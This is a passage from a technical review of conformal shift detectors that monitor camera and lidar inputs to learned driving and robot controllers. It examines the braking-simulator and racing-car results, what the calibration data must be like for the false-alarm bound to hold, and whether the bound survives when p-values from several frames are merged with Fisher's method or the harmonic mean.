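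The shortcut helps least with unusual frames. If the new frame is 0.50 away from A, B could be as close as 0.10, so the program can't rule B out. A shifted frame may therefore need nearly all 141 comparisons, and a real-time system has to allow enough time for the slowest case.

The standard conformal calculation then turns the score into a p-value. Yang and colleagues put about 40% of the ordinary runs into the proper training set and drew 1,000 calibration frames from the rest. Their p-value includes the "+1" that Cai and Koutsoukos left out. The detector combines the p-values of the last few frames with a harmonic mean. Under their theorem, the probability of an alarm on an unshifted window is at most ε. To test this, they split the clear-weather runs at random ten times and varied ε from 0.01 to 0.2. On average, the false-alarm rate per window stayed below ε.

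The 2022 detector had no such bound. It used the memories to estimate how dense the training data are around a new frame, giving more weight to memories that represent many training images. A frame counted as unusual if this density fell below a threshold, and the detector raised an alarm when enough recent frames were unusual. Yang and colleagues chose both thresholds by trial.

The newer score doesn't account for how many images a memory represents. A single odd training image, such as one with a smeared lens, can become a memory, and every later frame with a similar smear will then look ordinary. This doesn't affect the bound, but it can reduce the test's power.

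### Showing the difference

Because the nearest memory is a real image, the detector can display it next to the frame that caused the alarm and show where the two differ. SSIM produces a value for the area around each pixel, so the program colours the pixels where dissimilarity exceeds a chosen threshold. In the published examples, this heatmap marks a cyclist in front of the car and lines that an attacker painted on the road. An engineer who sees cyclists marked in several alarms has a fairly clear hint to add cyclists to the training data.

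The heatmap is a less clear hint when the whole scene has changed, as in heavy fog, where almost every pixel differs from the nearest memory. If the marked pixels are scattered over the image, the 2022 system raises the alarm without showing the heatmap. The heatmap also shows only how the image differs from the nearest memory, and those differences may not be why the learned component fails. For example, if a car is slightly further to the left in that memory, the heatmap can mark the car's outline as well.

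### Results in the braking simulator

The main tests use the emergency-braking system of Cai and Koutsoukos, but with a smaller training set of 4,488 images whose rain settings range from 0 to 10. With d = 0.2, the program reduced about 2,000 proper training images to 141 memories. Yang and colleagues set ε to 0.01 per window of six frames and compared their detector with the autoencoder of Cai and Koutsoukos and the β-VAE of Sundar and colleagues.

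On 26 clean runs, the autoencoder raised two false alarms, while the memory detector and the β-VAE raised none. A difference of two runs could easily be chance. The memory detector took 19 milliseconds to score a frame, the autoencoder 56 and the β-VAE 107, so only the memory detector kept up with the camera.

The memory detector and the autoencoder both detected every shifted run, so the table gives their average delays. For the β-VAE, it gives the number of missed runs and the AUROC.

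| Shift | Runs | Delay, memories (frames) | Delay, autoencoder (frames) | Missed by β-VAE | AUROC of β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 74 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74 | 0.480 |
| Night | 27 | 0.0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.975 |
| Fog | 27 | 0.07 | 6.41 | 27 | 0.291 |
| Snow | 27 | 6.0 | 1.29 | 27 | 0.992 |
| Bicycle ahead | 27 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 27 | not given |

The memory-based detector was slower only in snow. Yang and colleagues explain that it must wait for a complete window of six frames, or 0.3 seconds, before it can raise an alarm.

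The zero delay for heavy rain is weak evidence of fast detection. The training images cover rain settings up to 10, but the delay is counted from when the setting passes 20. By then the rain has been outside the training range for some time, and the autoencoder also has a delay of zero. The result therefore can't be compared with the 12 to 21 frames that Cai and Koutsoukos measured, because their training data extended to 20.

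The β-VAE missed all 27 snow runs, even though its AUROC on snow was 0.992, meaning that snowy images almost always scored higher than clean ones. Its threshold was too high. Both baselines take their thresholds from validation data, whereas the memory detector derives its own from ε and the calibration scores. If the β-VAE had used conformal p-values, it would probably have caught most of the snow. Part of the memory detector's lead over this baseline therefore comes from calibration, not from the stored memories. In fog, no threshold would have made the β-VAE work well, because its AUROC of 0.291 means that foggy images usually scored lower than clean ones.

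The samples are also small. The 95% upper confidence limits are about 11% per run for false alarms and about 4% for missed heavy-rain runs.

### The painted lines

Yang and colleagues also tested their detector on the recordings in which painted lines mislead a learned steering controller. It flagged all 105 runs, including the 64 that ended in a crash. Its alarms came on average 60.19 frames before the crash, compared with 21.41 for the autoencoder and 69.19 for the β-VAE.

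These warning times may not measure much. Two different settings, one with 69 memories and one with 26, both gave exactly 60.19 frames. The β-VAE, which judges single frames, was exactly 9 frames earlier, and a 10-frame window is complete exactly 9 frames after its first frame arrives. Both results would be expected if the two detectors raised the alarm at the first opportunity in every crash run. As in the earlier tests with painted lines, there is no false-alarm count for unpainted roads to rule this out.

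The scores seem to carry some information, though. At lower values of ε, the detector flagged fewer of the painted runs but still predicted every crash. The 2022 detector also predicted every crash at its best settings, and its published percentages imply alarms in only 5 to 9 of the 41 runs without a crash. But its warnings came much later, 5 to 16 frames before the crash, and Yang and colleagues picked those settings after seeing results on the same runs.

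### A racing car with lidar

The second case study is a harder test because it uses a real car, a small racer from the F1/10 competition that steered through an L-shaped track using lidar. A lidar sensor sends out beams of light and measures how long each takes to return, which gives the distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction. The car's neural network controllers had learned in a simulator, where they never crashed. On the real track, shiny surfaces deflected some of the beams, so the lidar readings showed open space where there was a wall. An earlier study of the same car had found that crashes tended to coincide with such reflections.

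Yang and colleagues built the memories from 8 simulated runs and took 4,000 calibration scans from 10 others. Because a scan is a single row of numbers, they repeated the row to form a rectangle before applying an image distance. They then tested the detector on 236 real runs to see whether it raised an alarm before a crash. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages, which fit 56 crashes, although the paper's text gives 55.

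| Detector | Crashes predicted, of 56 | False share of crash predictions | Crash-free runs with an alarm, of 180 | Average warning (scans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 memories, window of 10 | 48 (86%) | 36% | 27 (15%) | 23 |
| 24 memories, window of 10 | 51 (91%) | 41% | 35 (19%) | 25 |
| 24 memories, window of 20 | 42 (75%) | 18% | 10 (6%) | 14 |
| Autoencoder | 48 (86%) | 77% | 173 (96%) | 120 |
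| β-VAE | 55 (98%) | 76% | 178 (99%) | 130 |

The baselines raised an alarm in nearly every run, so their high rates of predicted crashes mean very little. The memory detector did distinguish runs that crashed from those that didn't. The setting that caught the fewest crashes also raised by far the fewest unnecessary alarms.

The article calls the third column the "false prediction rate", which is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate in the theorem. The false prediction rate is the fraction of runs with an alarm that did not end in a crash. It depends on how common crashes are, and almost one run in four in this data set ended in a crash.

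The theorem bounds the probability of an alarm on a single window of data from the same process as the calibration data, here the simulator. The bound ε is 0.001 per window in the first two settings and 0.0005 in the third. None of the study's test runs came from the simulator, so the false share of 18 to 41% doesn't contradict these values, and the study can't confirm them either. Even the crash-free runs took place on a real track with real reflections, so an alarm there may have detected a genuine but harmless shift.

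The older, 2022 version of the detector did about as well on this task. At best, it predicted 82% of crashes with a false share of 23%, which is between the results for the settings in the table. Conformal p-values mainly added the bound and a principled way to set the threshold.

### Costs and limits

Building the memory set for the braking system took about 10 minutes, while training either autoencoder took about 3 hours. There is no network to tune, and an engineer can look through all 141 memories to see what counts as ordinary driving for the detector.

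The designer still has to choose d. It doesn't affect the validity of the bound, as long as the choice comes before calibration, but it limits how precise the score can be. Every memory is itself a training image, so the score can't be lower than the distance to the nearest training image. If the memories still cover the training set, the triangle inequality also limits how much higher it can be:

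distance to nearest training image ≤ score ≤ distance to nearest training image + d

With d = 0.2, a frame 0.05 away from the training data can score 0.24, while a more unusual frame, 0.15 away, can score only 0.15. A smaller d makes such reversals less likely but requires more memories.

In the 2022 braking tests, raising d from 0.2 to 0.3 cut the number of memories from 145 to 36 and the time per frame from about 20 to 6 milliseconds. The detector then missed 2 of the 27 bicycle runs, up from none, but in heavy rain it missed at most one run instead of two. Yang and colleagues changed the alarm threshold along with d, so it is hard to say which change affected the number of missed runs.

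The growth of the memory set is a more serious concern for a car that has to drive everywhere. The number of memories depends much more on the variety of the images than on how many there are. At d = 0.2, the full set of 4,488 braking images needed 145 memories, and the later study's set of about 2,000 needed 141. The images for the steering controller needed 243 memories even at d = 0.5. At the speeds measured in 2022, between 300 and 400 memories would use up the 50 milliseconds between frames. Newer graphics cards would raise this number, but a car that drives everywhere would also meet more varied conditions than those in the braking data, which cover only daytime, light rain and a car ahead. The running time of an autoencoder doesn't depend on the number or variety of its training images.

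The distance is also rather crude. SSIM compares patches at the same position in both images, so a bump in the road that shifts the picture by a few pixels can increase the distance even though nothing important has changed. A small obstacle can be important but barely increase the distance, as with the reconstruction error. If a pedestrian covering 2% of the image raises the local distance from 0.2 to 1, the average rises by only 0.016, which is tiny compared with d. The heatmap would mark the pedestrian clearly, but the detector only draws it after an alarm. The bicycle test doesn't show whether the detector can catch small obstacles, because the bicycle replaced the usual car and the image changed in two ways at once.

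### Nearest neighbours in pretrained features

Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 still use stored examples but compare features from a large pretrained image network instead of pixels. These features tend to change little when an object moves slightly and more when a different kind of object replaces it.

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, applied this to two robot arms, one reaching for a door handle and one placing an object in a bowl. They stored features of images from normal runs and scored each new image by the distance from its features to the nearest stored ones. The features came from a network trained with DINO, which needs no labels. They trained the network further on their own normal images because an off-the-shelf one detected anomalies less well, but this extra step makes a memory-based method somewhat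 less convenient. After an alarm, the robot pauses, then moves slightly, then starts again from a safer position.

They also chose the threshold that worked best on a labelled set of normal and anomalous images, so the detector has no bound on its false-alarm rate. The robot sometimes starts a recovery unnecessarily. They point out that normal images alone would be enough to set the threshold, so conformal calibration would be a natural addition.

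*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compared four pretrained networks and several ways of scoring their features. One score is the average similarity to every stored training image, which takes longer to compute as the number of images grows. A faster version compares the new image with a single average of all the stored features, so the time stays constant. However, one average can't represent several distinct kinds of scene as well as a set of memories can. Pretrained features combined with a model of their density outperformed existing detectors. Here too, the threshold was set using some shifted examples.

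Small obstacles are easier to detect if the memory holds parts of images. *AnomalyDINO* (2025), a method for finding defects in manufactured objects, stores a feature vector for each patch of a normal image and compares each patch of a new image with its nearest stored patch. It produces a map of anomalies as well as a score, and a single flawless reference image can be enough. Road scenes vary far more than images of a manufactured object, so the same approach would need a much larger memory for driving.

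*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents FIDeL, a detector that monitors robots that learn tasks from human demonstrations. FIDeL combines patch features with conformal thresholds. To save space, it stores the mean and standard deviation of the features for each patch and moment of the task instead of individual images. It matches a new image to the most similar moment, which allows for robots that work faster or slower than the demonstrator. It sets a separate threshold for each patch and moment.

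On ten household and industrial tasks, FIDeL reached an AUROC of 0.705, against 0.652 for the next best method and 0.499 for an autoencoder. On a soldering task, it reached 0.867, against 0.811 for the autoencoder. The score of 0.705 is far below the near-perfect figures in the braking simulator, probably because real tasks have more varied and subtler anomalies.

FIDeL also passes each alarm, with its heatmap and a matching image from a demonstration, to a model that processes both images and text. This model dismisses alarms whose causes look harmless, such as a person walking past in the background. This step can only remove alarms, so it can't increase the false-alarm rate, but it also removes a few alarms triggered by real failures.

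The nearest-neighbour score can also be used to limit the probability of a missed failure instead of a false alarm. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts an aircraft's state a short time ahead, converts the prediction's nearest-neighbour score into a p-value, and alerts the pilot when the p-value exceeds ε. Here ε is the upper limit on the probability of a miss, and the measured miss rates stayed below it. The ranking argument is the same, but a bound on misses requires calibration examples of unsafe flight. A carmaker could simulate a known hazard to get such examples, but could not do so for a shift that nobody has thought of.

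## What must the calibration data be like for the bound to hold?

The bound on false alarms comes from ranking a new input's score among the calibration scores, so it holds only if the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs. Frames from one drive share the same weather, road and camera, so they resemble each other more than they resemble frames from another drive. A thousand frames from twenty drives can therefore provide much less information about the next drive than one frame from each of a thousand drives.

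### Frames from a few drives

The proof by Yang and colleagues assumes that the new frame and the calibration frames are independent draws from one distribution. For their braking tests, they drew the 1,000 calibration frames at random from only about 20 runs.

Drawing frames at random removes their order, but they still come from only 20 runs. In the extreme case, all frames of a run have the same score. A new run is then equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking of runs, so it ranks highest with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. If it does, each of its frames scores higher than all 1,000 calibration frames and gets a p-value of 1/1,001. At ε = 0.01, the false-alarm rate per frame is therefore 4.8% instead of 1%. On average, 20 out of 21 new runs have no false alarms, and the other has one on every frame.

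Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, study data of this kind, with the example of children sampled from classrooms. They assume hierarchical exchangeability, which means that the groups are exchangeable with one another and so are the observations within each group. Their method gives each of K calibration groups the same total weight, however many observations it contains. For a shift detector, it leads to this p-value:

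p = (1 + sum over the K runs of the share of the run's frames that score at least as high as the new one) / (K + 1)

With 20 calibration runs, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 4.8%, even if each run has a million frames. A detector with a threshold below that never raises an alarm, and a threshold of 1% requires at least 99 runs.

The formula also bounds the false-alarm rate when frames are pooled. At ε = 0.01, the pooled detector raises an alarm when at most 9 of the 1,000 calibration frames score at least as high as the new one. If each run contributes 50 frames, the runs' shares of such frames add up to at most 9/50, so p is at most 1.18/21, or 5.6%. If the runs are exchangeable, the pooled detector's false-alarm rate can therefore be several times the nominal 1%, but no more than 5.6%.

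Video frames come in a definite order, so they are not exchangeable even within a run. The result still applies to a frame picked at random from the new run, so it limits the average share of a run's frames that cause a false alarm. The false alarm rate at a particular moment, such as the last few metres before the stationary car, can be higher.

Pooling seems to have done little harm in the simulator, where the average false-alarm rate stayed below ε. But the simulated runs resemble each other much more than real drives do.

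The exchangeable unit can also be larger than a drive. Twenty drives on one afternoon share weather, and all drives of one prototype share a camera. If the bound must cover the next car off the production line, the unit is the car. A calibration set from a single prototype then contains one unit, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/2.

### The false-alarm rate of one calibration set

Even with independent scores, the bound is an average over possible calibration sets, and the false-alarm rate of the one set in use may be higher. The distribution of this rate follows from three steps:

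1. Replace each calibration score by the probability that a new in-distribution score exceeds it. If the scores have a continuous distribution, these n probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. The detector raises an alarm when the new score exceeds the ℓ-th highest calibration score, where ℓ is ε(n + 1), rounded down.
3. The false-alarm rate of this calibration set is therefore the ℓ-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers.

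This quantity has a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, and so

mean = ℓ / (n + 1)

variance = ℓ(n + 1 − ℓ) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))

With 1,000 independent scores and ε = 0.01, ℓ is 10. Across calibration sets, the false-alarm rate has a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. The rate is above 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and above 1.5% for about 7%.

| Independent scores | ε | Mean rate | Standard deviation (points) | Rate that 1 set in 20 exceeds |
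|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 4.8% | 4.5 | 13.9% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.31 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.10 | 1.2% |

The standard deviation of the rate is roughly 1/√(εn) times its mean. To reduce it to a tenth of the mean, an engineer needs 10,000 scores at ε = 0.01 and 100,000 at ε = 0.001. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a simpler bound, under which the probability that the rate exceeds ε by Δ or more is at most exp(−2nΔ²). This bound is too loose to be useful for small ε. With 1,000 scores, ε = 0.01 and Δ = 0.005, the bound is 95%, while the exact probability is 7%.

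Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that this result requires independent data, not just exchangeable data. In the extreme case where all frames of a run have the same score, 1,000 frames from 20 runs behave like the 20 scores in the first row of the table. The false-alarm rate then has a mean of 4.8% and a standard deviation of 4.5 points, even though the engineer set ε to 0.01.

The adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues keep this rate at or below ε for every ε simultaneously, with probability 1 − δ over the calibration set. For 1,000 scores and δ = 0.1, the adjustment raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. With this adjustment, a detector at ε = 0.01 raises an alarm only if the new score is among the 4 highest, instead of the 10 highest.

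An engineer who fixes ε in advance can use the Beta distribution directly and allow the 6 highest. This still loses some power and requires more data. A rate of 1% with 90% confidence requires at least 230 independent scores instead of 99, and twenty runs can't support a rate below about 11% at that confidence.

### One score per run

The simplest way to handle dependence between frames is to compute one score per run. For example, the engineer can record the highest frame score from each calibration run and derive the threshold from these maxima. The detector then raises an alarm as soon as any frame's score in a new run exceeds the threshold. The probability of any false alarm during the run is at most ε, regardless of how the frames depend on each other.

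*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) uses a score of this kind to predict which states a machine can reach. The score is the largest weighted prediction error over all state variables and time steps, and it requires 19 calibration runs for an ε of 0.05. Calibrating each variable and time step separately would require dividing ε among them. With 12 variables and 100 time steps, each would get an ε of about 0.00004, which requires almost 24,000 runs.

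Using the maximum means that a harmless peak, such as one caused by a road sign that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, can raise the threshold for the whole run. Longer runs also tend to have higher maxima, so the lengths of new runs must come from the same process as those of the calibration runs.

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* also treats each complete run, such as an aircraft taxiing down a runway, as one data point. Some systems don't have natural runs, and the paper lists the restriction to repeated tasks as a limitation. Its detector updates only after each run, so it can inform decisions about later runs but can't trigger an intervention during the current one.

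*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) also uses observations from the start of the new group. If today's camera produces slightly higher scores than usual, the first frames of a drive can show this, and the detector can compare later frames with that baseline. The method uses half of these first observations to adjust the score and the other half for calibration.

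This can increase power but hardly lowers the smallest possible p-value. With 20 runs of 120 frames and 10 initial frames from the new run, the smallest p-value their weights allow is still 4.8%. The method also assumes that observations within a group are independent, but consecutive frames are dependent. The first frames must also be free of shift, because if a drive starts in fog, the detector adapts to the fog.

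### Dependence that fades with time

A single long recording contains only one run, but frames that are far enough apart may be nearly independent. One can therefore thin the recording, for example by keeping one frame per second, or cut it into blocks separated by gaps and compute one score per block. Both methods reduce the number of scores. An hour of video at 20 frames per second has 72,000 frames, but thinning to one per second leaves 3,600, and cutting it into one-minute blocks leaves at most 60. With 60 block scores, the lowest usable threshold is 1.6%.

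Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, show that ordinary conformal calibration can work reasonably well without discarding anything. They assume a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. Their results concern prediction intervals, but an alarm corresponds to a score outside such an interval, so the same bound applies to false alarms. For a score that uses one frame at a time and that the designer fixed beforehand,

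false-alarm rate ≤ ε + τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)

for any gap of τ frames. The coefficient β(τ) measures how strongly the frames before such a gap are related to those after it. It is the total variation distance between the true joint distribution of the two stretches and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

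If the dependence disappears after one second, or 20 frames, β(20) is 0. With 1,000 consecutive frames, the extra term is 20/1,001, so the bound rises from 1% to 3%. Reducing the extra term to 0.1 percentage points takes about 20,000 frames, or 17 minutes of video. If the dependence lasts ten minutes, as it might with the weather, an extra term that small takes 12 million frames, or 167 hours.

Barber and Pananjady's bound improves on an earlier one that has √(τ/n) in place of τ/(n + 1). In the example with 1,000 frames, the earlier bound adds about 14 percentage points instead of 2. Barber and Pananjady also construct series whose loss is about a quarter of their bound, so without further assumptions the bound can be tightened by at most a factor of about four.

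Scores computed from overlapping windows are dependent because neighbouring windows share frames. With 10-frame windows and 1,000 frames in total, the overlap raises the bound by 0.9 percentage points, even if the frames themselves are independent. At ε = 0.01, the bound almost doubles. Calibrating on windows that don't overlap avoids this but leaves only a tenth as many scores.

The main practical difficulty is that β(τ) is unknown, so the engineer has to estimate it or assume a value. Some influences, such as a dirty lens or a badly mounted camera, also don't fade during a drive. Thinning doesn't help with these, because keeping one frame per second from 20 drives still gives data from only 20 drives.

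Other recent guarantees for dependent data are harder to use with a typical calibration set. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves a bound under a related condition on fading dependence, with an error term that shrinks roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of observations. With 1,000 observations, this term exceeds 1 and makes the bound vacuous unless the constant describing the dependence is below about 0.01.

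*Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) finds that conditional guarantees are harder than average guarantees to extend to dependent data, and its own conditional result holds only in the limit of infinite data. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) adapts the jackknife to time series. The jackknife repeatedly refits a model with part of the data left out, so the engineer doesn't need a separate calibration set, which could help when drives are scarce.

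### Separate calibration for each condition

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between conditions. Suppose 90% of driving is dry, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and 10% is in drizzle, with a rate of 8.2%. The overall rate is 1%, but a car that mostly drives in drizzle has about eight times as many false alarms as its owner expects.

The remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each condition from the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the bound then holds within each condition, provided that the data are exchangeable. However, the engineer needs enough data for every condition, so with ten conditions and ε = 0.01, each needs at least 99 scores. These must come from independent runs if the run is the exchangeable unit. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an alternative in which a hierarchical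 statistical model supplements the data for conditions that have little with information from the others. This uses the data more efficiently but relies on a model of how the conditions are related.

The detector also needs the current condition as an input, preferably from a source other than the camera it monitors. When a condition has no calibration data, Angelopoulos and colleagues set the threshold to infinity. This is the safe choice for a prediction interval, because the interval then includes everything. But a shift detector with an infinite threshold never raises an alarm, even though it should report an unfamiliar condition.

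Making the conditions finer and finer doesn't lead to a guarantee for every exact situation. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove an impossibility result that carries over to continuous conditions such as rain intensity. If a detector guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most ε at every exact intensity, whatever the distribution of the data, then its probability of raising an alarm is at most ε for any score, however extreme. Such a detector has practically no power, so the engineer has to group intensities into ranges and accept a guarantee that holds only on average within each range.

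### Simulated calibration data for a real machine

The calibration scans for the racing car came from 10 simulated runs. If runs are the exchangeable unit, 10 runs can't support a threshold below 1/11, or about 9%, which is far above the 0.1% or less that Yang and colleagues used. Even with thousands of simulated runs, the bound would apply only to the simulator.

Hashemi and colleagues extend the guarantee to a real machine by assuming a limit g on the total variation distance between simulated and real scores. To guarantee a rate of ε, the engineer calibrates at a stricter level:

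adjusted level = 1 − (1 + 1/m)(1 − ε + g)

where m is the number of simulated runs. With 1,000 runs, ε = 0.05 and g = 0.03, the adjusted level is 0.019. If g is as large as ε, no threshold gives the guarantee. For example, if reflections push 5% of real scores above anything that occurs in simulation, the distance is at least 0.05, and a bound of 5% or lower is out of reach.

The method doesn't supply g. To guarantee a rate of 0.1%, an engineer has to show that the distance is smaller than that, which would probably take thousands of real runs. Calibrating directly on those runs would be easier.

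The training data, by contrast, can come from a simulator without affecting the bound. The ranking argument treats the score as fixed, so only the calibration data have to match real operation. Yang and colleagues could have built the memories from simulated runs and calibrated on real ones. Their data include 180 real runs without a crash, which is enough for a threshold of 1% per run, although they would then have needed more runs for testing. The bound would have covered new runs that end without a crash. But the detector would have treated some reflections as ordinary, and these reflections tend to coincide with crashes, so it might have missed more crashes.

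### What counts as "no shift"

The calibration data define what the detector treats as normal. In the braking simulator, a frame with a rain setting of 15 is in-distribution for Cai and Koutsoukos's detector but out-of-distribution for Yang and colleagues' detector, so an alarm on that frame would be false for the first and correct for the second.

For a car on real roads, "no shift" means a mixture of routes, seasons and times of day in certain proportions. If the engineer collects calibration data only in summer, autumn counts as a shift, and the bound does not limit the number of alarms in October, even if the car drives well. Including every season prevents these alarms but also makes the detector less sensitive.

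Suppose that 20 of 1,000 calibration frames show heavy rain and have the highest scores. At ε = 0.01, a new frame must score among the 10 highest to cause an alarm, so the detector flags only about half of all heavy-rain frames. Without those 20 frames in the calibration set, it would flag nearly all of them. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses this effect for calibration sets that accidentally contain outliers. The p-values become conservative, so the false-alarm rate stays below ε but power falls.

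Cleaning the calibration set by deleting the frames with the highest scores breaks the bound, because such frames still occur in operation. If the engineer removes the top 10 of 1,000 ordinary scores and keeps ε at 0.01, the false-alarm rate rises to about 1.9%. Engineers should therefore exclude frames based on a record of the conditions, such as rain-gauge readings or a driving log, and not based on their scores.

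## Does the bound survive when several frames are combined?

The conformal bound covers one p-value at a time, but the detectors for the braking system combine several before they raise an alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that judging single frames makes a detector oversensitive, since any odd frame can set it off. Yang and colleagues found that false alarms became rarer as they lengthened the window of frames, while the detector still caught every run with heavy rain. A window can also increase power. Six consecutive frames with p-values around 0.04 look suspicious together, though none would raise an alarm alone at ε = 0.01.

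A window of six frames might have the p-values 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.04, 0.2 and 0.5. A merging rule combines them into a single value, and the detector raises an alarm if that value is at most ε. The rule keeps the bound if the probability of an alarm without a shift is at most ε. This depends on how the p-values in the window are related. Frames taken 50 milliseconds apart show almost the same scene, so their p-values are unlikely to be independent.

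### Fisher's method

CODiT uses Fisher's method, in which the statistic is −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the p-values. For the example window, the statistic is 31.9. A chi-squared variable with 12 degrees of freedom is at least that large with probability 0.0014, so the detector raises an alarm at ε = 0.01.

This calculation assumes that the frames are independent. In the extreme case, all six frames are identical and share one p-value, p, so the statistic is −12 ln p. At ε = 0.01 the alarm threshold is 26.2, which the statistic exceeds whenever p is below 0.11. The false-alarm rate per window is then 11% instead of 1%. CODiT has a similar problem, because its p-values all come from random transformations of the same window.

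The p-values of different frames are not independent, even when the frames are unrelated, because the detector compares every frame with the same calibration scores. Bates and colleagues show that any two of these p-values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration scores. This correlation matters only when the number of combined frames is large compared with n. With 1,000 scores and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, their large-sample formula gives a rate of 1.02% for six frames and 5.8% for 1,200 frames, or one minute of video.

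They also derived a corrected threshold, which *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) restates. For the six-frame window, the correction raises the threshold only from 26.22 to 26.26. It accounts for the shared calibration set but not for the similarity between frames, which is the much larger problem in a short window.

### The harmonic mean

Yang and colleagues rejected Fisher's method for this reason and used the harmonic mean instead:

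harmonic mean = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ)

For the example window, the reciprocals add up to 135.3, so the harmonic mean is 6/135.3, or 0.044. This is lower than the ordinary average of 0.14 because the smallest p-values have the largest reciprocals.

Yang and colleagues say this method preserves the guarantee "without assuming that the conformal predictions are computed independently". Their first theorem states that the harmonic mean itself is at or below ε with probability at most ε. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* that this is false even for independent p-values. If those p-values are also continuous, the probability exceeds ε at every level.

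The proof compares the harmonic mean with Simes's method, which multiplies the k-th smallest of the n p-values by n/k and takes the lowest result, 0.075 for the example window. For independent p-values, the Simes value is at or below ε with probability exactly ε. The harmonic mean is never larger than the Simes value, so it falls below ε more often. Conformal p-values are discrete, and Chen and colleagues show that for such p-values the harmonic mean's probability of falling below ε can still exceed ε at some levels, but not at every level.

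The excess is small for a short window. With six independent p-values and ε = 0.01, the false-alarm rate is about 1.06%. The detector also uses a slightly stricter threshold than ε, a critical value from *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests* (Wilson, 2019), which developed the method for genetic studies with millions of tests.

Wilson's threshold comes from the distribution of the average reciprocal of the p-values. The reciprocal of a uniform p-value exceeds any large number x with probability 1/x, so it has no finite mean and the usual central limit theorem doesn't apply. A generalised version shows that the average of n independent reciprocals, for large n, approximately follows a Landau distribution with location ln n + 0.874 and scale π/2. The threshold is the reciprocal of this distribution's (1 − ε) quantile. For six p-values and ε = 0.01, it is about 0.0094.

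### The dispute over dependence

Wilson described the method as robust to positive dependence. Goeman, Rosenblatt and Nichols objected in a published comment, giving a model of dependent p-values in which the Landau threshold produces a false-alarm rate of 0.09 instead of the nominal 0.05.

Wilson's reply, *Trade-offs in model averaging using multilevel tests* (2019), accepts this result as an important limitation but denies that it shows an error. The reply concedes that the original paper didn't sufficiently qualify its claim that the assumption of independence can be relaxed. It then gives a condition for robustness, which is that the probability of one p-value being below x, given that another is, must approach zero as x does. Under this condition the false-alarm rate approaches its nominal value as ε becomes small, but it can be too high at ε = 0.05. A later paper, *Generalized mean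 p-values for combining dependent tests* (2020), acknowledges that the theory behind the threshold formally assumes independence.

Video frames probably violate Wilson's condition, because if one frame scores higher than almost all calibration frames, the next probably does too. But this alone doesn't break the bound. If all six frames are identical, their harmonic mean equals the shared p-value, and the false-alarm rate at the critical value of 0.0094 is 0.94%. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) notes that the same holds for every kind of mean. The patterns of dependence that can break the bound lie between independence and identical frames.

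A window of six frames lasts only 0.3 seconds, so its frames may be so similar that the window behaves much like a single frame. This may be why Yang and colleagues measured false-alarm rates below ε on average. Those rates are reassuring for this simulator, but they don't prove the theorem.

Wilson (2019) corrected two errors in the original paper, both concerning tests on subsets of a larger collection of p-values. These errors do not affect a detector that tests each window as a whole, so the correction has no bearing on the claim by Yang and colleagues.

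### The price of allowing any dependence

Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, calculated the factor by which the harmonic mean of n p-values must be multiplied to be valid under every form of dependence. For n > 2, a factor of e ln n is always enough, which is 4.87 for six p-values. Their exact formula gives 3.84 for six, and any smaller factor would fail under some form of dependence. They also prove that a factor valid at one level is valid at all levels, so an engineer who cares only about ε = 0.01 can't use a smaller one.

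Multiplying by 3.84 raises the example window's merged value from 0.044 to 0.17. An alarm at ε = 0.01 then requires a harmonic mean of at most 0.0026 instead of 0.0094.

With the critical value of 0.0094, the same result limits the false-alarm rate to 3.84 × 0.0094, or 3.6% per window, however the frames are related. The proven bound for ε = 0.01 is therefore 3.6%, not the published 1%. The proof assumes that each frame's p-value is valid on its own, which calibration frames pooled from about 20 runs don't ensure.

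### Can one frame trigger the alarm?

One purpose of a window is to prevent a single odd frame from causing an alarm. With the settings that Yang and colleagues used in the braking simulator, it doesn't. A frame that scores above all 1,000 calibration frames has a p-value of 1/1,001. Even if the other five have the highest possible p-value, 1, the harmonic mean is

6 / (1,001 + 5) = 0.006

This is below 0.0094, so the detector raises an alarm. The frame stays in the sliding window for six steps, and the detector flags all six windows that contain it.

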